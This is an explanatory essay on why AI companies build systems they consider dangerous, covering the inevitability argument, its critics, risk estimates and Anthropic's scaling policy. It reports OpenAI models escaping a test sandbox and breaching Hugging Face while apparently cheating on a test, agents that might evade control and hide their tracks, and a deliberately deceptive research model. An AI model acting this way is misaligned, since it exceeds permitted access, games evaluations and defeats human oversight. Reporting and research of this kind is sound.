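# Why AI developers build technology they consider dangerous: the inevitability argument, its critics, and secret versus open development

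## What the developers say about the danger

Many leaders and researchers at the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that the technology could kill humanity or permanently take control away from it, yet they continue to build it. Their chief justification is the inevitability argument, which holds that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, so careful people should be among the builders. Critics reply that nothing makes the outcome inevitable, and some suspect that the warnings are good for business. A related dispute is whether dangerous AI is safer when a few people keep it secret or when outsiders can examine it.

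The disagreement reached a mass audience in the week of Tuesday 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from very large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on the social network X, and he said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Nolan (2026) reported the post at length in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

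Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure around it, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call the work fake. In the interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

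Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this is an insider's impression, not a survey result. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

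People more eminent than Coxon had left AI companies with similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's more than 100 million. As Lichtenberg argues, the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right. The replies are stronger evidence, because Hubinger was describing the state of work he runs and still had his job.

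### The companies and what they fear

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also counts Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among the major Western labs, and Elon Musk's xAI makes the Grok models. Chinese companies compete with all of them. Worry about safety is part of the reason the field has so many competitors. Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have since presented their company as the more responsible one.

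The fear developers raise most often is loss of control. Engineers create a modern AI model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, not by writing it line by line, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system's overall behaviour. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed". Alignment is the work of making such a system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Pachocki separates goal alignment, whether the AI tries to do the task in front of it, from value alignment, whether it keeps to honest and humane principles in situations unlike any in its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

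Developers have two main ways of working on this, and he describes a weakness in each. They can reward good behaviour during training, usually by having another AI grade the model against written principles. This works well on average but depends on whether the training covered the situations that matter. They can also choose the data a model learns from early on, so that it starts with decent dispositions, but later training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend its decent-looking reasoning towards whatever earns the reward. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Marks writes more bluntly that developers can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but have nothing that aligns them robustly.

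Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. He worries about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and especially about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit foundation that same week, described the mechanism in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Once AI does all of the research, any improvement in training methods yields more and better automated researchers, who find further improvements. Diminishing returns and shortages of computing power slow this process. If the loop is strong enough to overcome them, he thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design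 behind today's language models.

Christiano calls the evidence on the strength of this loop very uncertain, and his forecast for full automation ranges from several months to several years. He is alarmed by how the loop could interact with the alignment problem. Developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. A sudden jump in capability would make that problem harder to solve and the consequences of failure worse.

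Misuse is a different danger because it requires a person with bad intentions. The usual examples are cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and loss of control to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator wanted. He also fears an extreme concentration of power. A few people with a large computer could do work that once took thousands of experts, and they would no longer need those experts to cooperate. This fear is a reason not to build the machine, but for anyone who distrusts a rival it is also a reason to build it first.

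### How likely they think it is

The heads of leading AI companies publicly acknowledged the danger more than three years before Coxon resigned. On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed by the time of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement contains no probability or date, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop developing AI.

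Several developers and scientists have since estimated the danger as a probability. People in the field call this p(doom), the probability of doom, but they do not all mean the same thing by doom, and lists in the press often treat estimates of different outcomes as if they were the same.

- Hubinger, September 2026: ">10% within the next decade" that AI kills all humans. The CNN report by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *Gambling with our lives*, gives his figure as under 10%, which reverses it.
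- Christiano, September 2026: 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He thinks most people could die if that happened, so his figure for mass death from this cause is presumably lower. He does not give one.
- Amodei, 17 September 2025: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer had asked for his p(doom), a term Amodei said he hated. His answer does not specify extinction.
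- Musk, October 2024: a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. That exchange appears in The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*.
- Hinton: 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attaches this to human extinction, and Lichtenberg attaches it to "AI-driven catastrophe".
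- Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, 2025: no number, but "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He described himself as optimistic all the same.

The full range of estimates is far wider. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

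He seems to be right about that. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and Christiano says his percentages don't come from a precise model. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, shows how unreliable the numbers are. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave 5% to AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The second number should not be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the wording evidently affected the answers a good deal.

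Whether the estimate is 4% or 25% matters less for explaining why developers continue, because hardly anyone would accept either risk from an aircraft or a medicine. The estimates are evidence of what developers believe, or at least say they believe, since critics dispute their sincerity.

### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, most of the case that AI could escape human control rested on theory and laboratory tests. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had escaped their closed environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code and models. Nobody had asked them to do this. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI asked the security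 firm CrowdStrike to check its account, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing.

The cheating incident supports a more modest part of the theory, that an agent pursuing a score may cross lines its developers thought they had taught it to respect. It is not evidence that the models wanted to seize power. Pachocki adds that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. By watching the agents, OpenAI found out which limits they had learned and which they had not.

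Several leaders changed their tone. Altman said it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", as quoted in AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). OpenAI paused its testing while it strengthened the closed environments, and Altman said that developers might have to pace their progress so that society could adapt. More than a thousand AI company employees took this suggestion further in an open letter the same week. By September Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Christiano cited the recent incidents as a sign that misaligned agents were no longer only a theoretical possibility. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that AI safety "won't be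 solved by any single company working in secret".

The leading models of late 2026 operate computers, carry out research projects and contribute new results in mathematics and science, and Pachocki thinks they are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. They also speed up the work of the companies that make them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handle much of that work. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and humans had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The fear is about the systems that companies will build next. OpenAI began training a significantly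 more powerful model on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned.

### Why they continue

Coxon asked in his own post, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" His answer, quoted in TheWrap, differs by company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have, but believe that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks cites commercial incentives and the belief that less careful developers are in the race. A commentary carried by NDTV adds that some builders think the benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, are worth the risk, and that some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Amodei, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), called what is coming a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

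For anyone who does not think the benefits are worth the risk, building dangerous AI to learn how to make it safe makes sense only if somebody will build it regardless. The same is true of building it before a careless rival does. Why, then, do people who put the odds of catastrophe this high believe that dangerous AI is coming whatever they do?

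## The case for building: it is coming anyway

Their answer is that other companies already know how to build it and could earn enormous sums by doing so. If one developer gives up, its competitors carry on with one rival fewer. In its strongest form, the inevitability argument has five premises:

1. If any one developer stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as soon.
2. It matters who is at the front when AI becomes truly dangerous, because some developers are more likely than others to lose control of it or misuse it.
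3. The developer making the argument is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. A place at the front allows safety research on the most capable models and brings influence over rivals and the law.
5. The benefits of powerful AI are very large if its arrival goes well.

Someone who accepts all five can wish that nobody were building AI and still conclude that they should build it. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, holds roughly this position. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10 and said he would like progress to be slower. But he thinks too many developers do not want to slow down at all, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He therefore rejects the common view that the race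 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down and each speeds up only for fear of the others. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects the developers who do not want to slow down would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

Karnofsky then imagines that everyone who shares his fears leaves the AI companies. He expects progress to slow only slightly, since the remaining developers would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay but thinks the world would be worse off overall. This is a forecast, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, whose president is his wife. The thought experiment does show that the argument depends on a developer's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the developer takes part and what would have happened without it.

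The argument can fail in several ways. If rivals would take ten years to catch up, a developer that stops delays the technology by ten years. If the developer is no more careful than the company that would take its place, it has only added another competitor to the race. And if nobody can control superintelligence, the outcome is the same whichever company builds it.

### From a private email to company policy

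Sam Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

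Altman did not explain in the email why he thought AI was unstoppable. He also gave little reason to expect his group to be safer than Google's, beyond the nonprofit and a promise to support all regulation. A month later he advised holding back a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

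Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group that turned the conversation to "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", as quoted in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. By September 2017, less than two and a half years after Altman's first email, the founders were arguing about which of them could be trusted and had begun to doubt their own premise that "we" are the careful ones. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that they all feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, and told him that the control he was demanding would let him become a dictator himself. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

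Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, published its own reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. The document starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was a lot of room for further growth. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated "and not the ones we hope for". It treated this progress as something to forecast and prepare for, although its own staff were helping to cause it.

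Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up dangerous technology, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It had dealt with this partly by holding back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

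Anthropic also described circumstances in which it would want everyone to stop. If very advanced AI proved impossible to make safe, its role would be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions so they could prevent anyone from building it. In a slightly less bleak case, developers might halt progress while researchers worked on safety. This plan makes sense only if institutions can still stop the technology, so Anthropic evidently did not consider it unstoppable under all conditions.

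Two months later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave their reasons in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world, and thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it was falling every year, and the number of builders was rising fast. Stopping them all, they argued, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. Yet they also proposed an international authority to inspect the largest AI projects, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability could grow each year. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. An authority could use most of what it needed to enforce such a limit to enforce a halt as well, so their proposal makes stopping look less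 hopeless than they concluded.

Amodei made the most emphatic statement in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and describes five dangers it would pose: AI with hostile goals, terrorists using AI to cause destruction, dictators or companies using it to seize power, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and the unpredictable side effects of very fast change. He thinks the odds of overcoming them are good if people act decisively.

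Near the end he explains that he does not propose stopping AI because he considers stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He thinks powerful AI probably became inevitable once people had invented the transistor, and perhaps as soon as they had learned to control fire. If any one company holds back, he expects its competitors to build it "nearly as fast".

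Only the last of these claims bears directly on what Anthropic should do. Even if the transistor made powerful AI inevitable, it did not determine whether AI would arrive in 2027 or 2077, and an extra fifty years would greatly help anyone trying to make it safe. Amodei's best evidence about timing is political. There are trillions of dollars a year to be made, and he reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures such as controls on chip exports. This shows that restraint is hard to achieve, not that it is impossible. By September, Amodei (2026) was himself calling for a slower pace, though not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

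Anthropic's official wording is more guarded than its chief executive's. *Claude's Constitution*, a document the company uses in training to shape its models' values, describes "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. When the document appeared in January 2026, Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) dropped the "if" and reported that Anthropic believes powerful AI is coming regardless. Anthropic also concedes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and describes its own strategy as a response to a world that lacks this wisdom and coordination.

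The argument now affects what Anthropic promises to do. Its earlier safety framework, which set out the safeguards it must have before training or releasing more capable models, committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

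The company does promise to delay in two cases. Both involve a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace its entire research staff or is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
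- If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The inevitability argument describes a close race against careless rivals. Neither promise applies in that situation, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says it had hoped that by the time AI reached the higher levels of capability, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate safeguards. It now judges that some parts of its original theory worked out and others did not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, conclude that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken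 their own commitments. If so, the policy will have increased the carelessness among rivals that Anthropic used to justify it.

Anthropic put this case to investors in October 2026, in the prospectus for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop it responsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi takes the document to mean that Anthropic will pace its progress only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2022 Anthropic had withheld its best model from the public to avoid adding to the race.

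### Reasons that do not depend on rivals

Developers have two other reasons for building, which would carry some weight even without competitors. The first is that they think the benefits outweigh the risks. Amodei expects powerful AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that more use of AI will generally do good, and that wide access will spread power and bring more people's ideas into research, though it also says it is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI.

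Someone who thinks the benefits of AI justify its dangers sees nothing to excuse in building it. But the real choice may be between building AI now and building it later, rather than between building it and never having it. If it is delayed, people will die of diseases that it could have cured. If it causes a catastrophe, those cures will be lost too, along with everything else. Large benefits are therefore a good reason to build powerful AI eventually, but also a reason to wait if a few more years of safety work would greatly reduce the danger. A developer who agrees with that and still builds at full speed has to argue that its rivals will not wait.

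The other reason is that researchers can study dangerous systems only by building them. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the worst problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a person judge which is right, do not work on small models. It also said that researchers need to see how a method holds up as models grow, and that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from large models.

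Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes one such project from 2023. Evan Hubinger's team set out to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with an open goal, such as answering questions helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the standard method of training a model on human ratings of its answers and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned Hubinger not to assume it would, since ordinary training could remove simple deception just because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but said that if the deception disappeared, it might only mean the team hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

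That experiment needed a model capable of deceiving people, but not obviously the best model in the world. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic planned to train dangerous traits into models too small to do serious harm, and ruled out doing so in models capable of it. The Hugging Face incident better supports frontier research, because OpenAI learned how its agents behaved under pressure by running very capable ones. Amodei similarly wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from.

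Even so, this reason only partly justifies building dangerous models. If people want superintelligence at some point, somebody will have to study dangerous models first. But people who are content to live without it don't need that research unless somebody else is going to build superintelligence anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* also describes a paradox at the centre of the company's prospectus. Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

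### Rival states and willing builders

In the national version of the inevitability argument, the competitor is another country. Amodei argues that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and there are so few ways to enforce a deal.

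This argument is stronger than the one about companies, because no authority can bind both the United States and China. A government can legally bind every developer on its territory, and Amodei himself wants a common legal framework to manage the race among companies in democracies. Congress could therefore in principle solve the problem of "If we don't build it, OpenAI will," although its law would not stop developers abroad.

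In the national version of the argument, a government worries that an enemy will keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else, whereas a company worries that a careless competitor will lose control. Precautions against one danger can make the other worse. Amodei admits that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

His solution is to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This would hold those states back for a few years, and democracies could use the lead to build more carefully. He describes the result as a "slight moderation" in the pace of development.

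The proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that AI almost emerges by itself. In a footnote he writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If so, powerful AI depends on scarce equipment that governments can withhold, including from companies at home. His objection to a general halt must then be about politics and enforcement, namely that no government would accept one while its rivals were free to continue.

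Accelerationists do not regret the race. They hold that nobody can stop AI and that nobody should, because faster progress brings the benefits sooner. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some builders may be happy to accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of creating the most successful business in history. He was guessing about his competitors' motives, so this is weak evidence that any particular builder thinks this way.

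Accelerationists think AI should go ahead, so they need no excuse for building it and use the inevitability argument mainly to persuade opponents that resistance is pointless. For cautious developers, though, the existence of accelerationists is an important part of the evidence that AI is coming anyway. One company's withdrawal is more likely to achieve little when another builder would keep going even if everyone else agreed to stop.

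### When joining would reduce the risk

Even if the claim about rivals is true, it does not follow that a careful developer should join, since its entry may make everyone move faster. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, considered this tradeoff before he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he weighs the useful things that only a frontier company is well placed to do against Anthropic's contribution to racing, to the earlier arrival of dangerous AI and to risky releases.

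A simple formula captures part of this comparison. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

q × (rival's risk − our risk) > added risk

Here q is the chance that the careful developer, by joining, displaces a less careful one at the decisive moment. The two risks in brackets are the chances of catastrophe if the rival or the careful developer leads at that moment. The added risk comes from speeding everyone up.

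Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rival's risk is 20%, the careful developer's is 10%, and q is 20%. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, there is a 20% chance of facing the 10% risk and an 80% chance of facing the 20% risk, which averages 18%, so joining lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But if the extra competition adds 3 points, the total rises to 21%, and the world would have been slightly safer had the careful developer stayed out. With the same 3 points of added risk, joining would break even only if q were 30%, or if the careful developer could cut its own risk to 5%.

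A developer can therefore do harm by joining the race even if, as in this example, it is twice as safe as its rival. Its extra care helps little if it is unlikely to be ahead when the lead matters.

The formula leaves out a developer's influence on others, which Karnofsky and Carlsmith think accounts for much of the value of building. Karnofsky thinks a frontier company can invent cheap safety measures that its rivals will copy, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. These could reduce the danger even if another company wins. In the illustration, the careful developer would break even if its influence cut the rival's risk from 20% to 18.75%, because that reduction would apply in the four out of five cases where the rival stays ahead. So a fairly small influence on others could matter as much as a large difference in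 the developer's own conduct, if the influence is real.

Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. The formula leaves out some of the harms he considers: Anthropic may be absorbing too many of the people who work on AI safety, its employees may become less willing to criticise it, and outsiders may take their presence there as an endorsement.

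The values that matter most are also the hardest for a developer to judge fairly. Founders who want to start a company have strong incentives to overestimate both their own caution and their chance of leading. OpenAI's founders wanted to create a better alternative to Google, and some of their colleagues later left to create a better alternative to OpenAI. Each new company is likely to consider how much its own work speeds up development but overlook the competitors it will provoke.

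The comparison also depends on the assumption that the rival will build the system if the careful developer does not. If a law or an agreement could prevent that, the risk of staying out would fall towards zero, and no value of q could justify joining.

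## The case for stopping: nothing makes it inevitable

Critics of the AI companies think that a law or an agreement could stop the rival too. Much of their quarrel with the developers is over the word "inevitable", which people use for at least four different claims:

1. People will build superintelligence some day.
2. They will build it soon, perhaps within ten years.
3. They will build it whatever any one developer does.
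4. They will build it whatever everyone does, governments included.

To justify building superintelligence, a developer needs to show that others would build it soon even if the developer stopped. Showing that people will build it eventually is not enough, because that could mean in ten years or two hundred. The developer needs to show only that nobody is about to stop everyone, not that nothing could. The claim that AI is unstoppable becomes useful when a developer wants to persuade a government not to try to stop it.

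The case for building looks stronger than it is when people move from "some day" to "now" without justifying the step. In *On Inevitability* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti gives the example of someone who argues, plausibly, that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years, and concludes that we should build superintelligence today. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since he will die some day, he might as well die now. He suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", so that "5-inevitable" would mean inevitable within five years.

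People also assume that if one developer can't prevent a technology, nobody can. Suppose five companies could each build superintelligence by 2030. Each could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, but a great deal might change if all five withdrew or a government stopped them. The same distinction limits what the critics can prove, because a company can agree that governments could stop everyone and still keep building until they do.

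### Whether anyone could stop it

Borretti argues that frontier AI is too centralised to be inevitable. He says two companies in the same city lead the field and spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. Two is probably too low, since Google DeepMind also trains frontier models, but the number is certainly small. Borretti adds that so few people can do the work that they keep moving between companies, and that only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea managed to build a nuclear weapon.

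The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) that governments could regulate AI development because it requires enormous arrays of chips, which very few companies can make. He quotes a technology entrepreneur who called regulation impossible "unless you control every line of written code", and replies that this might be true if anyone could build human-level AI on a laptop. Governments could order cloud computing providers to halt training runs that break the rules, and could apply those rules only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

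This is good evidence that governments could stop frontier development, at least for a time, but much weaker evidence that one company could. If, as Borretti says, the same few researchers move among the companies, and the companies adopt the same methods in the same years, then a company that drops out leaves rivals who already know how to do its work. His evidence that AI is stoppable therefore also supports the premise developers rely on. Developers can also point out, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023, that the cost of building powerful AI falls every year. Governments would have to keep lowering a $100 million threshold to cover the same systems.

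Lovely also says that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, but people did not know it was worth doing. Possibility alone therefore did not produce the technology, contrary to Sam Altman's 2019 claim that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely adds that humanity has deliberately held back from other technologies, such as human cloning. Now that people know large models are worth training, any future delay would also have to be deliberate.

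### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people worried about AI gave up on slowing it down before properly considering it. She says they spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading people not to build a bad one as hopelessly ambitious. By slowing down she means anything from reducing funding to halting one kind of research until it is safe. None of this necessarily requires a world government. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone benefits from eating it. If building superintelligence would probably kill the builder, accurate information about that risk might largely remove the need for an agreement.

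She then asks whether developers are really in an arms race. In her simplest game, two players each own ten units of wealth, and building weapons costs one unit. A player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other owns. She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, both players lose everything, either with certainty or with a 50% chance. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Arms race | Certain ruin if anyone builds | 50% chance of ruin if anyone builds |
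|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the rival does. If building is certain to bring ruin, it is always the worse choice. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so both can stop if each is confident that the other will.

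At other probabilities of ruin, the decision to build depends heavily on the rival. If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only when the chance of ruin is below 45%. If ruin counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, which is closer to how most people would regard extinction, that limit falls to about 8%. But if the rival is building anyway, joining in is better whenever the chance of ruin is below 90%, however terrible ruin would be, because the game assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Grace made up the payoffs for illustration, but the result explains why a developer can fear extinction and still race, a choice that depends almost entirely on its belief that the rival will not stop.

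Grace also built a model in which a second builder can reduce the danger. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of its safety work helps the other. In one example, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. The player does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because losing to a rival that benefits from half of that work is better than winning with an unsafe AI. Anthropic would dispute the assumption that a developer can fall behind and still do safety work that the leader can use. Grace concludes only that the right speed is far from obvious, since it depends on many uncertain numbers.

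The participants in AI development say they are racing, but Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that this does not make it a race, because what people are doing can differ from what is good for them. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours doing this has not learned that it should join them, since they may be making a mistake and might be talked out of it. Holden Karnofsky replies, in effect, that many of the participants do not want to be talked out of it.

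### The danger of stopping alone

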